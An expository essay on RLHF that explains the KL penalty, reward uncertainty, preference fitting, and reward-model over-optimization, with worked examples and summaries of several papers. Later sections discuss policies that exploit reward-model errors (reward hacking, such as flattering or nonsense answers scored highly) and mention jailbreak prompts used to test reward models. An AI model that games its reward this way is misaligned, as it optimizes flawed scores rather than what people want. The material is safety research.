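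The difference matters less in the common situation where the scored answers come from the reference policy. Suppose that engineers draw 1,000 answers from it and have people score them. About 600 will be A and only 10 will be C. The error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so C's score is about eight times as uncertain as A's. Rare answers then tend to have less reliable scores, so penalizing them is roughly a hedge against unreliable scores. Ziegler and colleagues trained their first reward model on samples of the original model's text, so their reason for the penalty fits this case.

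The penalty becomes a worse guide to reward uncertainty as evidence accumulates. With 100,000 answers, C would appear about 1,000 times and its error would be a tenth of what it was, but at β = 1 the adversary would still subtract 3.21 points from the same score. Engineers could lower β, but that would weaken the hedge for every response, including those that remain unstudied. If they collected comparisons on answers from a source other than the reference policy, such as experts, the reward model might be fairly accurate on responses that the reference almost never gives.

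The penalty has the opposite problem with common responses, where it offers very little protection against reward errors. Suppose that B is a flattering answer that labelers rate more highly than they would on reflection. The reference policy gives B 39% of the time, so the worst-case adversary subtracts only 0.21 from its score, and the optimized policy gives it 48% of the time.

Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent can translate uncertainty about its reward into a penalty, and say this is especially relevant to learning from human preferences. This makes sense as advice on choosing β, since a designer who trusts the reward model less should use a larger coefficient. But uncertainty about the reward can vary from one response to the next, and a single coefficient can't express that.

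### Three ways to use an uncertain score

If the penalty doesn't supply the missing uncertainty, one can add it to the reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution over its reward. They then derive an effective reward, a single number that stands in for the distribution in the usual formula for π*. Depending on the starting point, they get two different answers:

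Bayesian: β ln E[ exp(r/β) ]

Pessimistic: −β ln E[ exp(−r/β) ]

If the reward is normally distributed, these simplify to the mean plus an uncertainty bonus of variance/(2β) and the mean minus an uncertainty penalty of the same size.

If C's score has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, and the scores of A and B are certain, then at β = 1 C's effective reward is 7 under the Bayesian rule and 3 under the pessimistic one. C's probability is 25% with the plain score, 71% under the Bayesian rule, and 4% under the pessimistic rule.

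| β | C under the pessimistic rule | C under the mean score | C under the Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 24.7% | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 89.5% | over 99.9% |

The choice of rule hardly matters at β = 5, because the policy stays close to the reference whichever rule is used. At β = 0.5, the policy gives C almost never or almost always, depending on the rule.

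The Bayesian rule is the reckless one because it averages approval probabilities rather than rewards. In Korbak and colleagues' reading of the penalty, a judge approves a response with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). When the reward is uncertain, the Bayesian rule averages this probability over the possible rewards. Suppose for simplicity that C is worth either 7 or 3, with equal odds. At β = 1, approval is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely in the good case as in the bad one, so the good case dominates the average, and C's effective reward is 6.3 instead of 5. Equivalently, the rule gives what the reference policy would have written given that the judge approved. If the judge approved C, then C was very probably worth 7, so the rule treats the gamble much as if it had paid off.

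A formal value learner wouldn't reason this way, since writing a text gives it no evidence that the text is good. If it maximized expected reward minus the KL penalty, it would use the mean, and C would stay at 25%. So the "Bayesian" treatment of the penalty and the Bayesian treatment of the reward part company as soon as the reward is uncertain. (With a normal distribution the judge is only a loose picture anyway, as Hahami and colleagues note, because the approval probabilities need a highest possible reward and a normal distribution has none.)

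The pessimistic rule comes from a second adversary, who changes the agent's beliefs about the reward and incurs a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from the original beliefs. At β = 1, it lowers the mean of C's reward from 5 to 1 and incurs a penalty of 2, which is added back to give the effective reward of 3. This adversary changes the reward where the reward model is unsure, while the one that Brekelmans and colleagues found changes it where the policy has moved away from the reference. Pessimistic training involves both adversaries. The one that changes beliefs lowers C's score to 3, and the other lowers it by another 1.45 because C's probability, 4.3%, is still over four times what it was under the reference.

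Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic rule as a defence against errors in the reward model, but they mainly use it to explain three existing ways of combining several reward models' scores. Taking the mean is the rule's limit as β grows, and taking the lowest score is its limit as β shrinks. Subtracting a multiple of the variance is exact when the distribution is normal, but can be badly wrong otherwise. If C is worth 7 or 3, then at β = 0.5 the normal formula gives an effective reward of 1, which is lower than either possible value. The exact rule gives 3.35.

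The formula uses the same β to weight the penalty for leaving the reference policy and the penalty for doubting the reward, but Hahami and colleagues say that the two coefficients have distinct roles and that they set them equal for simplicity. The derivation doesn't determine how pessimistic to be.

Their paper contains no experiments, and the rule is only as good as the variance estimate it uses. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide one, and an estimate from five reward models is typically off by about 71%. The usual training data also leave out useful information, because a labeler who barely prefers one answer produces the same label as one who is nearly certain. The derivation does show that the penalty doesn't determine how to treat uncertainty. It can be combined with a preference for uncertain responses, an aversion to them, or indifference to them, which is the option ordinary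 training uses.

### Where a single estimate is enough

Ordinary training might still be right to ignore uncertainty about the reward. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can do well under the penalized objective by fitting one reward function and treating it as correct.

This goes against standard practice in the theory of learning from trial and error. A learner that gathers its own data usually needs optimism, a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, or it may never discover that some of them are good. A learner limited to a fixed data set usually needs pessimism, because an action may have the highest estimate only because of a few lucky observations. Both corrections require the learner to track its uncertainty, which takes a lot of computation for anything as large as a language model. Wu and colleagues use neither.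 Their learner fits the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable and then uses the corresponding π*. They call this greedy, though the policy is still random and still subject to the penalty.

Part of the explanation is that the penalty limits how far any response's probability can move from its value under the reference policy. Because the rewards here lie between 0 and 1, the limit is a factor of exp(1/β) in either direction. The learner therefore keeps trying every response that the reference policy tries, so it doesn't need an exploration bonus. Data from the reference policy also cover every response that the final policy might give.

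The other part is that the penalty makes small errors in the estimates less harmful. Without a penalty, if two responses differ by 0.1 in true reward and the estimates reverse their order, the learner picks the wrong one every time and loses the full 0.1. With the penalty, a small error in a score shifts the probabilities only slightly, and a slight shift from the best policy causes almost no loss. Wu and colleagues use a bound under which the loss is at most 1/β times an average of the squared error. If every estimate is off by 0.1, the loss at β = 1 is at most 0.01.

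For a fixed data set and Bradley-Terry comparisons, they show that the learner comes within ε of the best penalized score, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of comparisons reaches

(6/β) × exp(2/β + 1) × C × ln(N/δ) / ε

Here N is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C measures how poorly the data cover the reference policy's responses, and equals 1 when the data match that policy exactly. Halving ε only doubles the amount of data needed, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it would quadruple that amount. If the learner collects comparisons as it goes, its total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

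The required number of comparisons, however, rises steeply as β falls. With a million candidate reward functions, perfect coverage, an ε of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 200,000 comparisons at β = 1 and more than 10¹⁴ at β = 0.1. The rewards in the example with A, B and C span 4 points, so its β = 1 corresponds to β = 0.25 when rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The comparison counts are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. But the proof relies on the penalty keeping the policy near the reference, and it gives no useful guarantee once β is small.

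The researchers ran simulations with β = 1, six possible actions and a linear reward or preference model. The greedy learner improved at about the same rate as learners with added optimism but ended with slightly higher cumulative loss. The researchers call for large-scale experiments.

Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that the loss in these results equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the policy that would be best under the true reward and the same penalty, so it reaches zero only when the learner gets the whole distribution right. Often people only want a reward model to rank the best response first. Kang proves that the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, provided that the best response beats every other by a fixed margin under every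 reward function the learner considers. This condition rules out near ties, which must be common among the answers to an open-ended question.

Both papers assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. Wu and colleagues also assume that the comparisons follow the stated preference model, which is Bradley-Terry in one of their two cases. Under these assumptions, their learner can be wrong only because it has seen too few comparisons. For this kind of error, the penalty does reduce the need to represent uncertainty explicitly, as long as β isn't too small and the data come from near the reference policy.

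Now suppose that C is nonsense, but labelers can't tell and prefer it to A 98% of the time. Under the theorem, the true reward is whatever explains their choices, so C is 4 points better than A. By this measure, a learner that gives C 25% of the time at β = 1 has made no error. More comparisons only bring it to that policy sooner. The pessimistic rule wouldn't fix this, because with enough data the variance shrinks towards zero around the wrong score.

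A full posterior over rewards can fail in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward, and that their model of Alice leaves out systematic biases in how she designs rewards. If labelers reliably mistake nonsense for a good answer, a learner can detect this only if its model of their choices allows for the mistake.

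## What became of the model of human rationality

Language-model training does contain a model of how people choose, and it sits in the fitting of the reward model. For two responses a and b, Bradley-Terry fitting assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / ( exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) )

and finds the scores r that make the labelers' picks most probable. This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with λ fixed at 1 for every labeler and every question.

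### One λ for everyone

Fixing λ does no harm if all choices are equally reliable. Comparisons determine only the product of λ and the difference in reward. The fitted scores are therefore the true rewards times λ, and a designer can correct for this scaling by changing β.

Problems arise when labelers are more reliable on some questions than on others. Suppose the better of two answers is worth 2 points more than the other, both on an arithmetic question and on a medical one. Labelers judge arithmetic with λ = 2 and medicine with λ = 0.25, so they pick the better answer 98% of the time in arithmetic and 62% of the time in medicine. The fitted gaps are 4 points and 0.5. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 55 in arithmetic and by 1.6 in medicine. A gap of 0.5 would also result from a trivial difference that labelers see clearly, so the smaller change in medicine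 only resembles caution about unreliable labels. A formal value learner could keep a separate λ for each labeler and type of question, and learn it from questions whose answers are known.

Labelers also differ in what they want. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is, the instructions they had, or the errors they tend to make. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

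Suppose 60% of labelers rank a blunt answer above a gentle one and a gentle one above a rambling one, while the other 40% prefer gentle to rambling and rambling to blunt. The blunt answer beats each rival 60% of the time. The gentle answer beats the blunt one only 40% of the time but always beats the rambling one, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and gets the highest score. Without the rambling answer, the blunt one would score highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

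A vote also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to each of the 80% with high incomes and 20 points to each of the others. The average value is 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against the grant, so mentioning it gets a fitted score 1.4 points lower than leaving it out. At β = 1, training cuts the odds of mentioning it to a quarter. More data wouldn't help. The paper proves that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value when there is hidden context.

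It also proves that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank the responses correctly if the hidden influences add noise with the same distribution to every response. So ordinary carelessness does little damage to the ranking, and the errors to worry about are those that favour some responses over others.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a spread of scores for each response. The spread represents disagreement between labelers or criteria, so more data won't necessarily shrink it. They tested the idea on a public data set where labelers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

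| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The fourth and fifth models had no information about which criterion a labeler had used. Safety improves when each reply is judged by the bottom of its range, which penalizes replies that are excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. The spread alone does not improve safety. The figures describe how reward models rank replies, not how chatbots trained on those models behave. The method depends on disagreement between labelers, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

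### A shared taste for familiar text

Labelers do seem to share at least one leaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and to believe what is easy to read. They model the reward behind people's ratings as

r(y) = true reward of y + α ln π0(y)

plus noise, where π0 is a base model and a response with a high π0(y) is typical of human text. To measure α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a data set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness, so that any remaining difference in rated helpfulness had to come from something else. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. Read as a Bradley-Terry score, 0.57 means that a response that is one nat per token more predictable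 than its rival has odds of about 1.8 to 1 of being the preferred one.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly organized answer may be both more predictable and more useful, in which case part of α reflects a good reason to prefer it.

Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true reward / β )

so the bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose that only two jokes are possible, equally good, and that the reference policy tells them 60% and 40% of the time. If α equals β, the optimized policy tells the first joke 69% of the time, and if α is four times β, 88%. A larger β weakens the effect but can never make the second joke more common than it was to begin with. The penalty can't correct a bias toward typical text, because it favours typical text too.

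Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias plays a central role in mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give nearly the same response every time. Their measurement is stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it plays this role. They estimated α for log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the corresponding α would be about 0.006, which gives a power of only 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.6 at β = 0.01.

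The bias may not come only from labelers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models and found that most gave higher scores to more common English words. Seven did so even on a prompt about the "worst" of something. The paper suggests that this preference may come from the base models on which reward models are built. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs that some reward models favour the style of particular model families whose text is common in preference data. By contrast, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after the base stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

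A formal value learner could include α in its model of human rationality and subtract the bias from what it infers. But its designers would first have to decide that the taste for familiar text is an error rather than part of what people want, and they couldn't tell from the ratings, which look the same in both cases.

### The reference policy as a second reward

Typical text earns a bonus even if labelers have no bias at all, because the KL penalty contains one. Splitting the logarithm in the divergence gives

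expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0) = E[ r(y) + β ln π0(y) ] + β × entropy of π

where E is the average over the policy's responses and the entropy is −Σ π(y) ln π(y). Training with the penalty is therefore the same as training on two rewards, the learned one and β ln π0, with a bonus for randomness.

For the three answers with reference probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, ln π0 is −0.51 for A, −0.94 for B and −4.61 for C. Adding these to the learned rewards of 1, 2 and 5 at β = 1 gives totals of 0.49, 1.06 and 0.39. B has the highest total, so π* gives it most often. At β = 0.5, ln π0 counts half as much, and C leads with 2.70. Typicality bias raises the weight on ln π0 from β to β + α without raising the bonus for randomness to match, so the policy becomes less varied.

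Calling ln π0 a reward is so far only a way of arranging the terms. It would mean more if people wrote as Boltzmann choosers do, producing each text with a probability proportional to exp(λR(y)), where R is what they want. A base model that predicted them perfectly would then satisfy

ln π0(y) = λR(y) − a constant

for any given prompt. Its log-probabilities would be the writers' reward function, up to scale and a constant. The penalty would contain a second rationality model, applied to everyone whose writing went into the training text, and C's low probability would be evidence that people don't want C. This goes further than the Bayesian reading of the penalty, in which π0 is only a prior over text.

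Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. A language model computes a number for every possible next token, called a logit, and takes exponentials to turn the logits into probabilities. Boltzmann choice does the same with the long-run values of actions. So one can read each logit as the long-run value of a token, and get the token's immediate reward by subtracting the value of the position it leads to. Adding up the rewards along a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the log-probability of the response, times a scale factor, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Li and colleagues prove that the rewards obtained this way solve a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means that next-token prediction is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

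That part of the proof applies to any text, including random typing. To connect the recovered reward with what people want, Li and colleagues make the Boltzmann assumption again: the writers behave optimally for their true reward, apart from a preference for randomness. Under this assumption, they show that training a model on its own recovered reward reduces the worst-case bound on the loss from imitation, which then grows linearly with the length of the response instead of quadratically. A second round of this training brings no further improvement.

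### What the recovered reward is worth

Li and colleagues tried the method on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The reward recovered from a 7-billion-parameter model picked the better response 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best purpose-built reward model they listed. However, developers had already tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflected more than what people write on the web. Its accuracy ranged from 91.2% on safety to 53.2% on code. In a second experiment, reinforcement learning on the recovered reward raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

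An earlier test was less encouraging for plain prediction. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) derived a training objective that combines ordinary next-token prediction with a term that makes each token's probability agree with an estimate of how promising the text is before and after that token. Setting that term's weight to zero leaves only next-token prediction, so they could compare the two methods directly. They fine-tuned Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarization, translation and school mathematics. The combined objective gave somewhat better results and more varied text.

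They then checked whether the rewards each method implies agreed with the usual measures of quality, using rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Task and measure | Fuller inverse reinforcement learning | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, word overlap with a human summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, overlap with a human translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
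| School mathematics, correct answer with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Among the trained models' own responses, the reward implied by plain prediction barely correlated with quality. The fuller method also trained on some of the model's own attempts, learning to tell them from human text. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that this exposure was important for reward to correlate consistently with quality.

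The results conflict less than they seem to. RM-Bench uses prepared pairs of better and worse responses, and the worse response may well be one the model would rarely write. Log-probability can be good at rejecting such responses and still be useless for ranking a model's own typical output.

Log-probability also makes a poor target for optimization. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, point out that a policy maximizing expected log-probability puts all its probability on the most likely token at each step. They trained writing models on such a reward and found that the text drifted toward stock phrases, which they call triviality bias. A small KL penalty barely helps. If the reward is ln π0 and the penalty is measured against the same model, the formula for π* raises π0 to the power 1 + 1/β, which is 101 at β = 0.01. Favoring the most likely output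 this strongly may suit mathematics, where the most likely answer is often right, but it makes for bad fiction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier findings that human writing is not the text a model rates most probable, and that the quality of generated text drops when its probability is very high or very low.

Wang and colleagues' correction uses two models, a generalist and a specialist, which is the same model after fine-tuning on high-quality writing. They keep the specialist's log-probability as a reward and add a bonus for tokens that the specialist is more likely to produce than the generalist, phasing the bonus out for tokens that are already nearly certain. They applied the plain and corrected rewards to DeepWriter-8B, an existing writing model. Its score on literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with plain log-probability and rose to 74.2 with the correction. Other language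 models graded the writing, so these scores are only as reliable as their grading. In mathematics, another model's average score rose from 44.1 to 48.9 with plain log-probability and to 50.2 with the correction.

Both repairs add a comparison. Wulfmeier and colleagues compare human text with a model's attempts, and Wang and colleagues compare selected writing with general writing. How often people write something is a weak guide to its quality unless we also know how often worse writers write it. The KL penalty doesn't make this comparison because it uses only π0.

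### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

A base model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose 70% of people who write about a goldfish's memory say it lasts three seconds, and 30% say it lasts months. Under the Boltzmann reading with λ = 1, people value the three-second answer 0.85 points more. A more natural explanation is that the 70% want to tell the truth but are mistaken. The penalty still gives the false answer an advantage of 0.85β, which the learned reward has to overcome.

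A reference policy that strongly favors one answer is hard to overcome. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines reference policies that give one of two answers 99% of the time. If labelers prefer the rarer answer in 90% of comparisons, the optimized policy at β = 1 still gives it only 8% of the time. The paper treats the reference policy's influence as a bias inherited from an unaligned model. Someone who reads ln π0 as a record of what people want would treat that influence as evidence. Which interpretation is right depends on why people wrote the common answer so often, which can't be determined from the frequencies alone.

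Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation but not how rational the person is. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The crudest such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. So even with complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, the observer can't rule out any reward function.

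In one of their examples, a poker player holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand can beat it, but her opponent has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to her opponent, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards but predict the same move.

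Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among too many, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both planner and reward. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd: that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or that they are perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite. Each takes only a few lines beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation would have to specify every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that it must therefore be longer. Even if an observer found the sensible explanation, reversing both its reward and its planner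 would give another of about the same length.

Treating ln π0 as the writers' reward is very close to the explanation that people want exactly what they do. A Boltzmann chooser with λ = 1 and reward ln π0 writes text with exactly the probabilities in π0. So does someone with the reward −ln π0 who prefers worse options exponentially more often, and so does someone with no preferences who writes from habit. All three explanations predict the next token equally well, so improving prediction can't show which is right. Under the first, a common error never counts as an error, because more common text has a higher reward.

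This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, where many rewards fit the behavior of a person known to act optimally. Observing such a person in enough different environments largely removes Ng and Russell's ambiguity, but more environments may not help when the person's rationality is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method must build in assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. Bradley-Terry fitting makes a strong one, that every departure from what people want is random noise of a fixed size.

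### What people write about their own mistakes

This objection is weaker for language models, because people also write about what they were trying to do and where they went wrong. The text that trains a base model includes corrections, apologies, bad reviews and advice columns. The poker player may have told a friend later which of the two things she was after. To predict all this, a model has to learn a good deal about which acts people regard as mistakes, which gives it a far richer model of human error than a single λ.

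Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate part of this. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses, and that these judgments often agree. Since their theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A language model can copy those assumptions from people instead of deriving them.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing "I made a mistake" is also behaviour. It might be sincere, an excuse, or a way to end an argument. Using such statements as evidence about a person's aims requires assuming that they are mostly honest and accurate. That is also a normative assumption, though a much milder one than assuming that people never err systematically.

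The judgments also differ between people and can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a standard gambling puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change the values people report. A model trained on everyone's writing would learn many standards for what counts as a mistake, and somebody would still have to choose among them.

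The larger problem is that the KL penalty uses none of this. It depends on how probable the response is under the reference policy, not on what the same model would predict if someone asked whether the response was right. A base model may give the goldfish myth a probability of 70% and also predict the answer "no" when the next line of a text asks whether the claim is true, but only the 70% enters the penalty.

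Li and colleagues tested both of these uses with the same 7-billion-parameter model. One method scored responses by their log-probability. The other, an existing method, asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, log-probability was right 86.9% of the time and the "Yes" score 70.7%. On the hard pairs, log-probability fell to 49.4%, no better than chance, while the "Yes" score was right 57.8% of the time. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, and 57.8% is hardly reliable. But they suggest that a model can contain some information about which responses are mistakes that the probability of those responses doesn't reveal, and engineers who want to use that information in training have to include it through the learned reward.

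## How well the penalty guards against a faulty reward

Every learned reward contains errors, and the main reason for staying near the reference policy is to limit the damage they do. Measuring that damage requires comparison with a true reward at many points in training, and collecting enough human judgments to do this is very expensive. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which a large reward model provides the judgments instead of people.

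### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model's scores determined which response was labeled as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and held out the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

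The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The example with three answers shows the same pattern when C is nonsense worth 0 instead of 5. The reference policy earns a true reward of 1.38. The best penalized policy earns 1.41 at β = 5, 1.23 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 0.5, although its learned reward rises each time β is lowered.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning is roughly

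d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the curve is d × (a − b d). In both, b determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had about the same a but a smaller b, and even a small drop in b moves the peak much further out. If a/b rises from 2.5 to 3, the peak moves from 20 nats to 55. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of data.

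Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the gold score up to n = 60,000. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the predictions extended from about 6 nats to about 10.

Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits results from methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold score.

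Still, a gold model is easy for a proxy to learn from. Its labels in these experiments contained no noise, and it had the same type of architecture as the proxies. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they can't detect mistakes that both models would have learned from human labelers.

### What the penalty added

Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied β in a separate set. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but made no measurable difference to its gold score. Penalized runs followed the same gold curve and settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

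The extra proxy score follows from the formula for π*, which gives the highest learned reward possible for its divergence. The formula does not ensure that the additional reward reflects real improvement. Stopping early is still useful because the gold score falls after its peak, but in real training someone has to decide where to stop without a gold score to show where the peak is.

Divergence is also an unreliable measure of how hard a policy has pushed on the reward's errors. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how much of it is wasted. They prove that the best policy's gain in learned reward is exactly

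β × ( KL(π* ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π*) )

In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.68 and 0.36, and the learned reward rises by 1.04. One can estimate the gain before any training, using samples from the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model and a 7-billion-parameter safety model. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit on the gain at every divergence. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings.

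They also work out how a faulty reward hurts the best penalized policy. That policy depends on the exponential of each score's error divided by β, so reducing β magnifies the effect of an error very quickly. If C is worth 0 instead of 5, the best policy for the faulty scores earns less true reward than the best policy for the correct scores, by 0.02 points at β = 5, 0.40 at β = 1, and 1.64 at β = 0.5.

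### Several reward models and the errors they share

If the penalty mostly determines when to stop, an estimate of the reward's uncertainty might help identify which responses to avoid. The simplest way to get one is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They repeated the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored each response by either the models' lowest score or their mean score minus a multiple of the variance.

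With best-of-n sampling, the ensemble almost eliminated over-optimization and improved the final gold score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the ensemble reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The ensemble therefore allowed a smaller penalty but did not replace it.

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five reward models each overrate answers written as lists by 2 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the five reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45, but the average still overrates lists by 2 points. The variance between the models doesn't reveal this shared error, because it raises all five scores by the same amount.

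*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models. Models that performed equally well on familiar data gave very different scores once a policy had been optimized against one of them, so an ensemble had plenty of disagreement to use. Ensembles beat single models, and they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited features that every member overrated.

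Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on the average of n reward models, the gap between its true reward and that of a policy trained on the correct reward shrinks like 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero over training runs, which rules out shared errors, a case they leave to future work.

The KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models. It would discourage lists if the reference policy rarely wrote them, even if all five reward models scored them highly. If the reference policy often wrote lists, neither the penalty nor checking for disagreement would help much.

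### Caution about individual responses

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from a single reward model. Its method builds on a version of GRPO, which draws several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above average and less likely if it is below. Suppose four responses score 3.0, 2.1, 1.8 and 1.1, for an average of 2.0. A slightly different reward model could easily have put the second response below average, but probably not the first.

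For each response, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the score to the other side of the average. They give less weight to responses where this change is small, and reverse the update where it is smallest. The method adds almost nothing to the training time.

They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and to follow instructions, then measured how often a gold judge preferred the models' output to a reference answer. The ensemble in their comparison used three smaller reward models to keep the total size about the same.

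| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
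| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

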